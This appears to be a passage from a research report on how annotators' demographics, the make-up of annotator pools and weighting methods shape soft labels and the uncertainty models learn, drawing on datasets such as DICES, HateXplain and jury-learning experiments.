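*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the 990 conversations, found that Indian annotators' answers differed from one another about twice as much as US annotators' did. Women's answers were similar to each other's and significantly different from men's. But when 19 annotators returned four months later, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. Ten contradictions may be a tiny share of a person's answers, since each conversation had 25 questions, but one person had 3,199. For some people,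 the day they label may affect their answers more than any demographic group they belong to.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison using images, reports similarly mixed results. The researchers recruited 630 people in 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. About 32 of them rated each of 1,000 AI-generated images from 0 to 4 for how harmful they personally found it. Women's ratings averaged 1.08 and men's 0.85, while Black annotators' averaged 1.20 and White annotators' 0.77. The averages for the three age groups were within 0.01 of one another. When the researchers applied GRASP to whole age, gender and ethnic groups, only the ratio for Black annotators (1.12) remained statistically significant after correction. Among Black annotators from Generation Z, the ratio was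 1.38.

For a quarter of the images, most experts chose "safe" but the larger pool chose "unsafe", which is the opposite of the gap in DICES. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that images leave more room for interpretation than text, but the choice of images probably contributed too. The images came from a contest in which people submitted ones they considered unsafe, and the researchers favoured those on which the experts disagreed with the submitter or with each other. For 759 of the 1,000 images, at most two of the five experts had chosen "unsafe". The larger pool therefore had far more chances to rate an image unsafe when most experts had rated it safe than to do the reverse.

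### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring what a person will do from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give an example in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. White annotators may, on average, label African American English as toxic more often, but this needn't be true of every White annotator.

The image study shows that a difference between group averages can be a poor guide to how two individuals will differ. A randomly chosen woman gives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability is 0.57 for a Black annotator compared with a White annotator, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X.

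On a yes-or-no question, the 0.55 corresponds to a difference of ten percentage points between the groups. Suppose 40% of group A and 50% of group B would call an item unsafe. If we pick one person from each group at random, there is a 30% chance that only the person from B says "unsafe", a 20% chance that only the person from A does, and a 50% chance that they give the same answer. If we count half of the ties for each side, B comes out higher with a probability of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

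We can also calculate how much a person's group tells us about their label by splitting the pool's entropy in two:

H(p) = Σ_g w_g H(p_g) + I(y; g)

Here w_g is group g's share of the pool, p_g is the group's own label distribution, and y is the next label. The first term is the average disagreement within groups, and the second is the information that knowing the group gives about the label. For equal-sized groups A and B, the total splits as 0.993 = 0.986 + 0.007 bits, so knowing the group removes less than 1% of the uncertainty. Even for the lynching tree conversation, with equal numbers of Black and White annotators, knowing the group would remove only 0.085 of 0.997 bits, or about 9%.

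The same ten-point difference can still change a dataset. If 45% of one group and 55% of another would call an item unsafe, the majority label depends on which group the developer recruits, even though guessing each person's label from their group would be right only 55% of the time. Averaging over many people reduces the effect of individual variation but preserves a consistent difference between groups. With 1,000 people from each group, the standard error of the difference would be about two points, so a ten-point gap would be easy to detect.

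In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 US annotators and started with a model that had a separate output for each annotator. Before these outputs, they added a shared layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they randomly assigned annotators to groups of the same sizes.

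Group layers based on the real groups worked no better than those based on random groups. For women's labels, the F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was significant.

This experiment is a demanding test of demographics, because the model had already learned each person's habits from that person's own labels. But the 2025 study by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found that describing a person's demographics barely improved predictions even when the model had never seen that person's labels, a case where a group average might still have helped. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that their dataset covers toxicity in general, and they would expect group layers to help more with comments about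 the groups in question.

### What share of the variation is demographic?

Several papers estimate the influence of demographics, but their figures often measure something else. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six annotators. It attributes 8% of the variance to demographics and most of the rest to the tweets.

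The reported variances don't support the 8%. They are 33.72 for the tweet, 5.54 for the annotator and 0.30 for the language, and this type of model also has a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The tweet accounts for 79% of the total, the annotator for 13%, the language for 1% and the residual for 8%. The 8% is therefore the residual. The model estimates the effects of gender, ethnicity and so on separately, so this total doesn't include them.

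The 79% attributed to the tweet is a poor guide to disagreement, because differences between tweets would explain all the variation in the labels if all annotators agreed on every tweet. Disagreement is variation among labels for the same tweet, so the relevant comparison leaves out the tweet and its language. Of the remaining variance, 63% comes from stable differences between annotators. These differences remain after the model accounts for demographics, so people of the same age, gender, ethnicity, education and region still differ a great deal in how readily they call a tweet sexist.

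Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant effect of gender or age on the labels. Region and ethnicity seemed to matter more. Annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist compared with otherwise similar annotators in Europe, and Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds compared with otherwise similar White annotators. Together, these effects give a Black annotator in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a White annotator in Europe, so neither figure alone describes that annotator well. Language may also matter, since only 24% of those who labelled the English tweets came from English-speaking countries.

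Homan and colleagues' analysis of chatbot conversations gives a higher figure. The attributes in their model explain 28% of the variance, or 30% with combinations such as ethnicity and gender. But the attribute with the largest effect was the phase of data collection. The phases differed in their conversations and in where the annotators lived, so an unknown part of the 28% is unrelated to demographics.

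Other evidence suggests that demographics explain only a small part of the differences between annotators. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites Deng and colleagues' analysis of eight datasets, in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variance between annotators.

Annotators' attitudes may explain more of their disagreement than demographics do. Maurer and colleagues split the D3 annotators randomly in half, with similar demographics in each group, and analysed the groups separately. The only attribute with a clear effect of its own in both groups was how much importance annotators placed on protecting vulnerable people from harm. About half of the effects they found appeared in both groups, so patterns found in even a large pool may not appear in another sample of similar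 people.

In a fourth dataset, the strongest predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator was comfortable seeing the comment and whether they thought a site should remove it. Both answers are also judgements of the same comment, so they explain less about the rating than they seem to.

### Which tasks show group differences?

The table combines the evidence by task. "Weak" means that averages differ but a person's group says little about their label.

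| Task | Group differences |
|---|---|
| Judging content about a particular group | Strong in some cases, by ethnicity and political views |
| Sexism in tweets | Strong by region, though language may contribute; none found by gender or age |
| Offensiveness across countries | Weak but reliable by region and age; none found between men and women |
| Safety of AI-generated images | Weak by ethnicity and gender; almost none by age |
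| Safety of chatbot replies | Weak overall, with larger differences for some combinations of ethnicity and gender |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments in the US | Weak and uncertain by ethnicity and age; none found between men and women |
| Politeness of emails | Weak by age, ethnicity and education; very small by gender |
| Answering questions about a passage | Weak, and due to accuracy rather than opinion |

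Findings on gender are the least consistent. In 2022, Biester and colleagues found no significant differences between genders on four language tasks, according to Orlikowski and colleagues. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a study of sentiment labels that found systematic disagreement between ethnic groups but not between genders. But women gave higher harm scores than men in the image study, so developers can't assume in advance whether gender will matter.

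The effect of demographics seems to depend more on an item's content than on the type of task. The same 104 people split sharply by ethnicity over the lynching tree item, although ethnicity had no clear effect across chatbot conversations overall. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a similar 2022 finding by Goyal and colleagues that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other people did.

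A developer with a limited budget could therefore choose annotators to suit each item's content instead of balancing every group on every item. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women from different backgrounds label items with slurs aimed at women, while items that groups see alike may need fewer labels. However, it is hard to know in advance which items will divide groups. The lynching tree is an obvious candidate, but few people would predict that Millennials and older annotators would disagree about how a chatbot should change the subject.

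## How does the make-up of the pool bias the uncertainty a model learns?

A model trained on soft labels learns how its annotator pool divides over an item. If one group is overrepresented in the pool, the model learns a division that leans towards that group, and its uncertainty can be too low or too high. Whether it is too low or too high depends on how much of the disagreement is between groups and how much is within them.

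### Disagreement within groups and between groups

If group g makes up a share w_g of the pool and its members choose label k with probability p_gk, the pool's share for that label is pₖ = Σ_g w_g p_gk. Putting this average into the entropy formula gives

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ = Σ_g w_g (−Σₖ p_gk log₂ pₖ)

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy between one group's label distribution and the pool's. Like the training loss, it splits into an entropy and a KL divergence, so

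H(p) = Σ_g w_g H(p_g) + Σ_g w_g KL(p_g‖p)

The first term is again the average disagreement within groups. The second term is the groups' average divergence from the pool, which is the information term from the earlier split. It is zero when all groups divide their labels in the same way, but also when the pool contains only one group.

Suppose members of group A call a comment offensive with probability 0.1 and members of group B with probability 0.9, and each group makes up half the population. The table shows what three pools would record, with entropies in bits.

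| Pool | Share "offensive" | Within groups | Between groups | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 90% A | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| A only | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The disagreement within groups stays the same because A and B are equally divided internally. All the missing uncertainty comes from the second term.

The loss matters if a moderation system acts on the model's estimate. Suppose the system publishes a comment when the estimated share is below 0.2, removes it when the share is above 0.8, and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. With a model trained on the even pool, this comment goes to a reviewer. A model trained on the 90% A pool estimates 0.18, so the system publishes the comment, although half the population finds it offensive. The system publishes the comment without review whenever A makes up more than 87.5% of the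 pool, and removes it without review whenever B does. The entropy is 0.68 bits whether the pool is 90% A or 90% B, so it doesn't show which mistake the system will make.

### When a skewed pool looks too uncertain

A skewed pool can also overstate the uncertainty. Suppose A's members call a second comment offensive with probability 0.5 and B's with probability 0.95. A pool of A alone has an entropy of 1 bit. In the even population, the share who call the comment offensive is 0.725 and the entropy is 0.85 bits, of which 0.64 is within groups and 0.21 between them. Leaving out B removes the disagreement between groups, but it raises the entropy within groups by more, because B's members mostly agree with one another. For a yes-or-no label, a skewed pool overstates the uncertainty whenever its share of yes answers is closer to one half than the population's.

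Both errors can occur in the same dataset. The table adds a third comment, which both groups call offensive with probability 0.3.

| Probability for A, for B | Entropy, even population | Entropy, 90% A pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5, 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Because the skewed pool reverses the ranking, a model's entropy could correlate perfectly with that of its own annotators and still put these comments in the opposite order from the population's.

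Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't remove the bias. On the first comment, the standard error of the 90% A pool's estimate falls from about 0.09 with 20 labels to about 0.01 with 1,000, but the estimate settles on 0.18 instead of 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty shrinks, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong share. Three annotators drawn at random from the population would give a smaller average squared error (0.083) than 1,000 drawn from this pool (0.103). Testing the model on held-out labels from the same pool won't reveal the bias.

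Few real items divide groups as sharply as these comments do. For the lynching tree conversation, replacing an all-White pool with an even mix of Black and White annotators would change the majority label but raise the entropy only from 0.94 bits to just under 1. Entropy is more sensitive to the make-up of the pool when few people object. If 5% of one group and 15% of another would call an item offensive, the entropy is 0.29 bits for the first group and 0.47 for an even mix. A skewed pool is therefore most likely to distort the measured uncertainty of items on which annotators seem to nearly agree.

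### The PAIR simulation

Survey researchers routinely correct skewed samples by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. In *Correcting Annotator Bias in Training Data*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also works for training data. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels from the under-represented group until each group's share of the labels matches its share of the population.

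Eckman and colleagues started with the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment on annotation layouts. For each tweet, they drew 12 of its 15 real labels and calculated the share p that called it offensive. They then invented a population with equal numbers of two types of people. Type A calls the tweet offensive with probability p − β, or zero if that is negative, and type B with probability p + β, capped at one. The bias β ran up to 0.3. They repeated the procedure for hate speech.

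They created four datasets from each population. The last column of the table gives the expected share of "offensive" labels for a tweet on which neither type reaches its limit.

| Dataset | A labels | B labels | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | p |
| Unbalanced 1 | 6 | 3 | p − β/3 |
| Unbalanced 2 | 9 | 3 | p − β/2 |
| Adjusted (PAIR) | 6 | 3, each used twice | p |

They trained RoBERTa on 2,000 of the tweets, five times per dataset, and tested it on 500 others. To measure calibration, they took the average absolute difference between the model's probability for a tweet and the share of "offensive" labels in the balanced dataset.

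For offensive language, the calibration error of models trained on the balanced data didn't rise with β. Models trained on either unbalanced dataset had larger errors, which grew as β increased. PAIR worked here, since models trained on the adjusted data did about as well as those trained on the balanced data.

The F1 scores fell for all the datasets as β rose, but barely differed between them. They differed so little because a change in a tweet's expected share alters a yes-or-no prediction only if the share crosses one half. At β = 0.3, the first unbalanced dataset lowers the expected share by up to 10 points, which could not move half of the tweets across one half because their original shares were at most 0.17 or at least 0.92. A developer who checks only F1 could easily miss that the model's probabilities are wrong.

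The hate speech results were much less clear. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech labels, which means type A's probability often reaches zero. For a tweet with an original share of 0.08 and β = 0.3, type A's probability is zero and type B's is 0.38, so the population's share rises to 0.19. Raising β therefore makes hate speech labels more common as well as more disputed. Rarity may not fully explain the results, because at β = 0.3 at least half the tweets also reach a limit for offensive language. But some of those probabilities are limited at zero and others at one, so the effects on the overall rate partly cancel.

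Eckman and colleagues then repeated the training with only the tweets whose original share was between 0.4 and 0.6, where neither limit applies. PAIR restored calibration for hate speech as well as for offensive language. But the restriction left only 360 tweets for hate speech and 267 for offensive language. The F1 scores for hate speech still showed no clear pattern, and the adjusted model's score dropped unexpectedly at β = 0.3.

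The simulation's design also favours PAIR. Every annotator belongs to one of two known types, the type is the only cause of the bias, and the bias is the same size for every tweet until it reaches a limit. The types differ by 60 percentage points at β = 0.3. A difference of about ten points, like the one between women and men in the study of AI-generated images, would correspond to β = 0.05, and the first unbalanced dataset would then shift the share by less than two points. Eckman and colleagues also generated each dataset only once, so their five training runs don't show how much the results depend on which labels were drawn. The experiment shows that a model can learn a pool's bias and that weighting can remove it under favourable conditions, but not how much weighting would help with a real dataset.

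### The price of weighting

Copying labels is a simple form of post-stratification, in which each annotator's weight is

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

In the first unbalanced dataset, A supplies two-thirds of the labels but should supply half, so each A label gets a weight of 0.75. Each B label gets 1.5, twice the weight of an A label, so using the B labels twice has the same effect. A developer can also apply the weights directly in the soft label or the loss, which avoids copies and allows weights that aren't whole numbers.

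The copies add no information. If a B annotator clicked the wrong answer, the adjusted dataset contains the mistake twice. The statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures the cost:

effective n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For PAIR this gives 9² / (6 × 0.75² + 3 × 1.5²) = 81 / 10.125 = 8. The adjusted dataset appears to have 12 labels per tweet but has only nine, which are about as informative as eight unweighted labels from a balanced pool.

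One label in nine is a small loss, but the loss grows quickly as the pool becomes more skewed. The ratio of the real to the effective sample size is called the design effect. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) gives it as the sum, over groups, of each group's squared population share divided by its pool share. The table applies this formula to a population that is half A and half B.

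| B's share of the pool | Weight of each B label | Design effect | 100 labels count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 1.13 | 89 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.78 | 36 |
| 5% | 10 | 5.26 | 19 |
| 1% | 50 | 25.25 | 4 |

In the last row, one person supplies half of the weighted label distribution.

Having too few people from a group raises the design effect more than having too many. The design effect is 1.64 when the population is 90% A and the pool is 50% A, but 2.78 when those percentages are swapped, even though the gap between pool and population is the same. A developer who plans to weight the labels can therefore recruit extra people from a small group and give each of them less weight.

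Weighting can make individual soft labels worse. For a tweet with p = 0.5 in the first unbalanced dataset, the bias adds β²/9 to the average squared error. Weighting removes that but adds (0.25 − β²)/72 in sampling noise, so it lowers the error only if β is above one-sixth, or equivalently if the types differ by more than 33 points. Weighting can still improve a model when the types differ by less than this, because sampling noise tends to cancel across items in training, while a bias in the same direction on every item doesn't.

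If the groups don't differ at all, weighting only adds noise. Eckman and colleagues therefore advise developers to find out which characteristics affect the labels in a task before collecting data on those characteristics and calculating weights.

### Where weighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is absent from the pool. If the pool contains only A, B's share of the pool is zero, and calculating B's weight would require dividing by zero. The developer can still calculate limits on how much the whole population would disagree. Suppose the A annotators call a comment offensive 10% of the time. If B is a tenth of the population, the share of the population that would call the comment offensive must be between 0.09, if nobody in B would, and 0.19, if everyone in B would. The entropy is then between 0.44 and 0.70 bits. If B is half the population, the share could be anywhere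 from 0.05 to 0.55, and the entropy from 0.29 bits to the maximum of 1.

*proxymate* (2026), a tool for checking whether one set of measurements can stand in for another, recommends four options when weighting fails: report limits of this kind, collect labels from the missing group, claim results only for the people the pool covers, or report separate results for the well-covered groups. Only collecting labels from the missing group can recover that group's label distribution.

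Bias is harder to detect when a group's annotators differ from the rest of that group. People over 60 who do paid tasks online may judge a comment differently from other people over 60. Suppose B's annotators call the first comment offensive with probability 0.6, but the whole of B would do so with probability 0.9. The 90% A pool then gives an unweighted share of 0.15. Weighting raises it to 0.35, still short of the true 0.5. The developer can't detect the remaining error from the weights or the effective sample size.

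Election polls offer some evidence that this happens in practice. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a 2014 simulation study of Korean polls, in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic bias because these attributes explained too little of how people voted. They may explain just as little of how annotators assign some labels.

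Weighting by more attributes creates a different difficulty, because cell weighting gives every combination, such as women aged 18 to 30 in one region, its own weight, so the pool needs people in every combination. Hadfield and Konya show how hard that is with seven rounds of a survey about AI, each with about 1,000 people from around 60 countries. They scored each round by one minus the total variation distance from the world's population, so 1 would be a perfect match. The average score was 0.99 for gender but only 0.34 for country, gender and age combined. Even an ideal choice of 1,000 people would score about 0.79 on the three combined, because there are 2,699 combinations.

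A method called raking avoids this by using only the total for each attribute. It adjusts the weights until the pool has the right share of women, then the right share of each age group, and repeats the steps until all the totals match. But a pool with the right shares of women and of Black annotators may still have too few Black women. In labels for chatbot conversations, combinations of gender and ethnicity had clearer effects than either attribute alone.

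Weights also depend on what annotators report about themselves, which isn't always accurate. If a fifth of the people recorded as B belong to A, the recorded B annotators call the first comment offensive 74% of the time instead of 90%. Weighting them to half the total gives a share of offensive labels of 0.42 instead of 0.5.

### Weighting or balanced recruitment?

A developer can instead recruit the right number of people from each group at the start. With ten labels from A and ten from B on the first comment, the estimated share has a standard error of about 7 points. With 18 from A and two from B, weighting still gives the right share on average, but the standard error rises to 11 points. Without weighting, the estimate from those 20 labels would be 32 points too low on average.

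Balanced recruitment also ensures that every chosen group is represented, with enough labels to see whether the groups really differ. But it costs more. In the earlier budget, adding 20 labels per image from a group that makes up a tenth of the workforce doubled the bill. It also shares the main weakness of weighting, because a quota for people over 60 on an online platform still recruits only those who use the platform.

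Recruiting evenly across groups and weighting the results afterward work well together. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 chatbots. They collected similar numbers of comparisons from each of 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and then weighted the results to census data. Even recruitment gave them enough data on small groups, and the weights kept those groups from counting too much in the overall ranking.

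A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The model magistral-medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. The youngest group called 9.7% of comparisons a tie and the oldest 12.5%, so a pool of young annotators would understate how often people have no preference.

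These results don't isolate age, because participants chose their own topics. Older people may have asked about different things, in which case part of the difference comes from the topics. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplies annotators and has a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters. Still, a developer who wants to know which chatbot people prefer in real use has reason to worry about a pool made up mostly of people under 35.

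### Who is in real annotator pools?

Developers often can't calculate weights for an existing dataset because its creators didn't record or publish who the annotators were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated how annotators were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but gave their language proficiency for only 24% and their training for 19%. They also often left out demographics. In a set of 72 tasks that people checked by hand, the papers never reported annotators' political orientation, although political views affect some judgements of toxicity.

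Reporting improved over the period, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that a reporting checklist introduced in 2022 produced a substantial immediate improvement. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models reported less than papers that created datasets. The real rates may be even lower, because the search terms favoured papers that emphasised their annotation work.

Papers on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, also often omit annotators' demographics. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 29 benchmark papers that involved human annotators. Seventeen gave no demographic information, and none of the 29 gave age, gender or ethnicity.

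Even projects that set out to include different cultures can have uneven demographic records. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several Asian countries, took some demographic data from suppliers' records and some from a voluntary survey that only part of the workforce answered. In India, the annotators were balanced by gender, but only two women and two men covered each of three language groups.

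Where papers describe their annotators, many of the pools are young. In *HPSv3* (2025), which collected preferences between images, 89% of annotators were between 18 and 40. The paper presents this as an advantage because such people know current fashions. That may be true if they are the intended users, but a model trained on their choices is a poor guide to the tastes of people over 60. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) recruited 193 annotators through a university's online forum, and most were young and university-educated. The paper acknowledges that this limits what the labels show about the wider population.

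A survey of data workers suggests other differences that age and gender weights would miss. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company, and its partner TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. The union published the results in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). Of those who answered the questions, 52% were women, 80% were White and 8% were Black. About a third reported a disability, and the median wage was $15 an hour. Some said in interviews that they did this work because illness or caring for relatives kept them from other jobs.

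The exact percentages are unreliable, because the survey reached people through social media and workers' networks, and many respondents may have had complaints about their jobs. But a larger survey, WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, found a broadly similar pattern among more than 5,000 people who do data work through online platforms in Europe. Many were highly educated, and they were often migrants or combined the work with caring for family members. If these circumstances affect how people judge a text, weighting by age, gender and ethnicity won't remove the resulting bias.

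The make-up of the pool matters especially for preference data, in which annotators choose the best of several chatbot responses. Developers use these choices to train language models to give responses people prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare three public datasets of this kind, including one from Anthropic and their own, which Meta released.

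| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Annotators in balanced subset | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | None | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 473 in two countries | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 2,215 in five countries | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The balanced subsets match on age, gender and ethnicity. In HH-RLHF, each annotator made almost 1,500 comparisons on average, so the dataset depends heavily on the habits of a few people. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so neither shows how people divide over a particular choice. A model can learn from such data that people disagree about similar prompts, but the developer can't check the model's uncertainty on any one of them. Community Alignment allows this check for some prompts.

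Even a balanced pool of annotators can only disagree about the responses it sees. Zhang and colleagues asked representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses that expressed different values. The English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four responses to a prompt, 60% to 80% of the sets contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Annotators who would have preferred such a response can't show it by choosing among the four. Zhang and colleagues got more varied sets by asking a model to write four responses with different values in one go, and they used this method for Community Alignment.

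Much less is public about the pools behind commercial chatbots. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documentation for six families of language models. For an early GPT model in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, of whom 53% lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers about sensitive content and about which responses were better, which would have excluded some dissent before labelling began. The annotators for Anthropic's early work on Claude all lived in the United States. About 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

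Chalkidis found no information about who the annotators were for the more recent models in the review, which ran up to GPT-5 in August 2025. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't state whether or how the companies used human preference data. Without the annotators' demographics, outsiders can't calculate weights or an effective sample size for these pools, or tell which groups are missing.

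## Whose disagreement should count?

Training on soft labels keeps dissenting votes in the data, but a group's size in the pool still decides how much its votes weigh. Suppose a group supplies 5% of the labels. If g is the share of the group that calls a comment offensive and r is the share of everyone else, the pool's share is

p = 0.05g + 0.95r

A group that makes up 5% of annotators can change p, the share of annotators who find a comment offensive, by at most 0.05, even if all its members agree. If the whole group finds a comment offensive and 10% of the other annotators do, p is 0.145. A system that publishes every comment with p below 0.2 would publish this one without review.

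The group can change that system's decision only if between 15.8% and 21.1% of the others call the comment offensive. In a majority vote, the range is 47.4% to 52.6%. Both ranges are about five points wide, so soft labels change which comments the group can decide but don't widen the range in which its votes matter.

Weighting can help a group that the pool under-represents. *Dealing with Disagreements* describes the people who do paid tasks online as mostly young, and gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from theirs. But weighting doesn't help a group that makes up 5% of both the pool and the population, because the pool already represents it correctly.

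### Disputed posts in HateXplain

HateXplain contains 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) compared three ways of training BERT on it. The table shows accuracy against the majority label. The last column gives the model's average confidence when it was wrong about a post on which annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

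| Training | Agreed posts | Disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Separate output for each annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy on any kind of disputed post. Muhumuza and colleagues also report that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts followed the majority, which conflicts with the 55% to 58% in the table. They probably got the 70% by subtracting from 100% the 29% to 31% of predictions that matched a dissenting annotator. If so, the 70% includes predictions of a label that no annotator chose.

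Accuracy can't show whether a model has kept the minority's view, because even a model that has learned its soft labels perfectly predicts the majority's label. Confidence is more informative. It fell somewhat with soft labels and further with separate outputs, but Muhumuza and colleagues averaged those outputs to get a prediction, so the prediction still tended to match the larger group's view.

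Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these disagreements. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hate speech or offensive, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. These pairs seem to have read the post the same way but set different thresholds for hate speech, and more annotator training can't settle which threshold a developer should use.

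### Five possible answers

Researchers who keep annotators' individual views in their data call the approach perspectivism. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe a range of practices from "democratic" labelling, which weighs everyone's view equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, where developers ask only some people. They argue that developers should openly choose a point on this range for each task.

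The democratic answer is to ask the general public and give everyone's labels equal weight. Everyone has to live with a society's norms, and equal weights avoid ranking people's judgement. But some people are more affected by a decision, or know more about it, than others. For example, a majority that never encounters a particular slur can outvote the people who hear it every week.

Another answer is to ask the system's users. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) imagine a news-sharing site whose members keep disagreeing with an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier. The site's owner rebuilds the classifier around people who resemble the members. This works well if the harm stays within the site, but if a forum exists to mock some outside group, its users are the wrong people to ask. Personalization goes further by giving each user a separate model, which could show people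 misinformation they already believe.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) favour the judgments of the people a text is about. They argue that this group suffers most from a harmful statement and probably has the most relevant experience. However, members of the group often disagree with one another, and some texts are about two opposing groups. If a post accuses one religious group of attacking another, both could claim to be its target.

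Experts are the obvious people to ask about medical images, and expertise can matter for social media too. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than annotators without that background. But experts have less authority over questions of value. When the trust-and-safety experts in DICES disagreed with the annotators, the experts' knowledge of the rules didn't establish whose view of harm was right.

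The fifth answer is a jury whose members the developer chooses openly. This makes the choice visible but still leaves someone to make it.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because moderation involves several questions. An expert may know best whether a phrase is a coded threat, and the people it targets may know best how threatening it feels. The site's users or the public should decide whether the site allows it. If all these people are asked only whether the phrase is "toxic", they have to answer all three questions with one label.

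### How the jury model reaches a verdict

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset in which 17,280 annotators rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. Their model predicts how a given annotator would rate a comment, much as a film recommender predicts how a viewer would rate a film. It combines a representation of the comment with learned representations of the annotator and the groups that person belongs to.

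A developer describes who should fill each of 12 jury seats, such as "Black woman" or "conservative". The system randomly picks annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict, so that a few badly predicted jurors have less influence. A verdict of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Suppose group A's members would rate a comment 0.65 on average and group B's would rate it 1.85. With b seats for B, the expected verdict is

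v = [0.65(12 − b) + 1.85b] / 12 = 0.65 + 0.1b

A jury with three seats for B gives the comment a score of 0.95, and a jury with four gives it 1.05, so one seat decides whether the comment is labeled toxic. The average over a pool that is 5% B would be 0.71. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

The model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer per comment. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how individuals rate comments. The full model reduced error most on Black annotators' ratings, from 1.12 to 0.65.

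Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Some of those changes may be due to the jury verdicts coming from a different model, rather than to the new composition. Comparing the verdicts with those of a jury that had the dataset's composition would have separated the two effects. The moderators were also an unusual group to decide who counts, since all were under 35.

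Simulated jurors may be least accurate for the annotators who disagree most with others, which is where they matter most. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods for predicting individual annotators on 46 datasets in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* On a scale from 0 to 4, the average squared error rose by about 0.4 with each standard deviation of extra disagreement between an annotator and the others. Having more labels from an annotator made no significant difference to accuracy.

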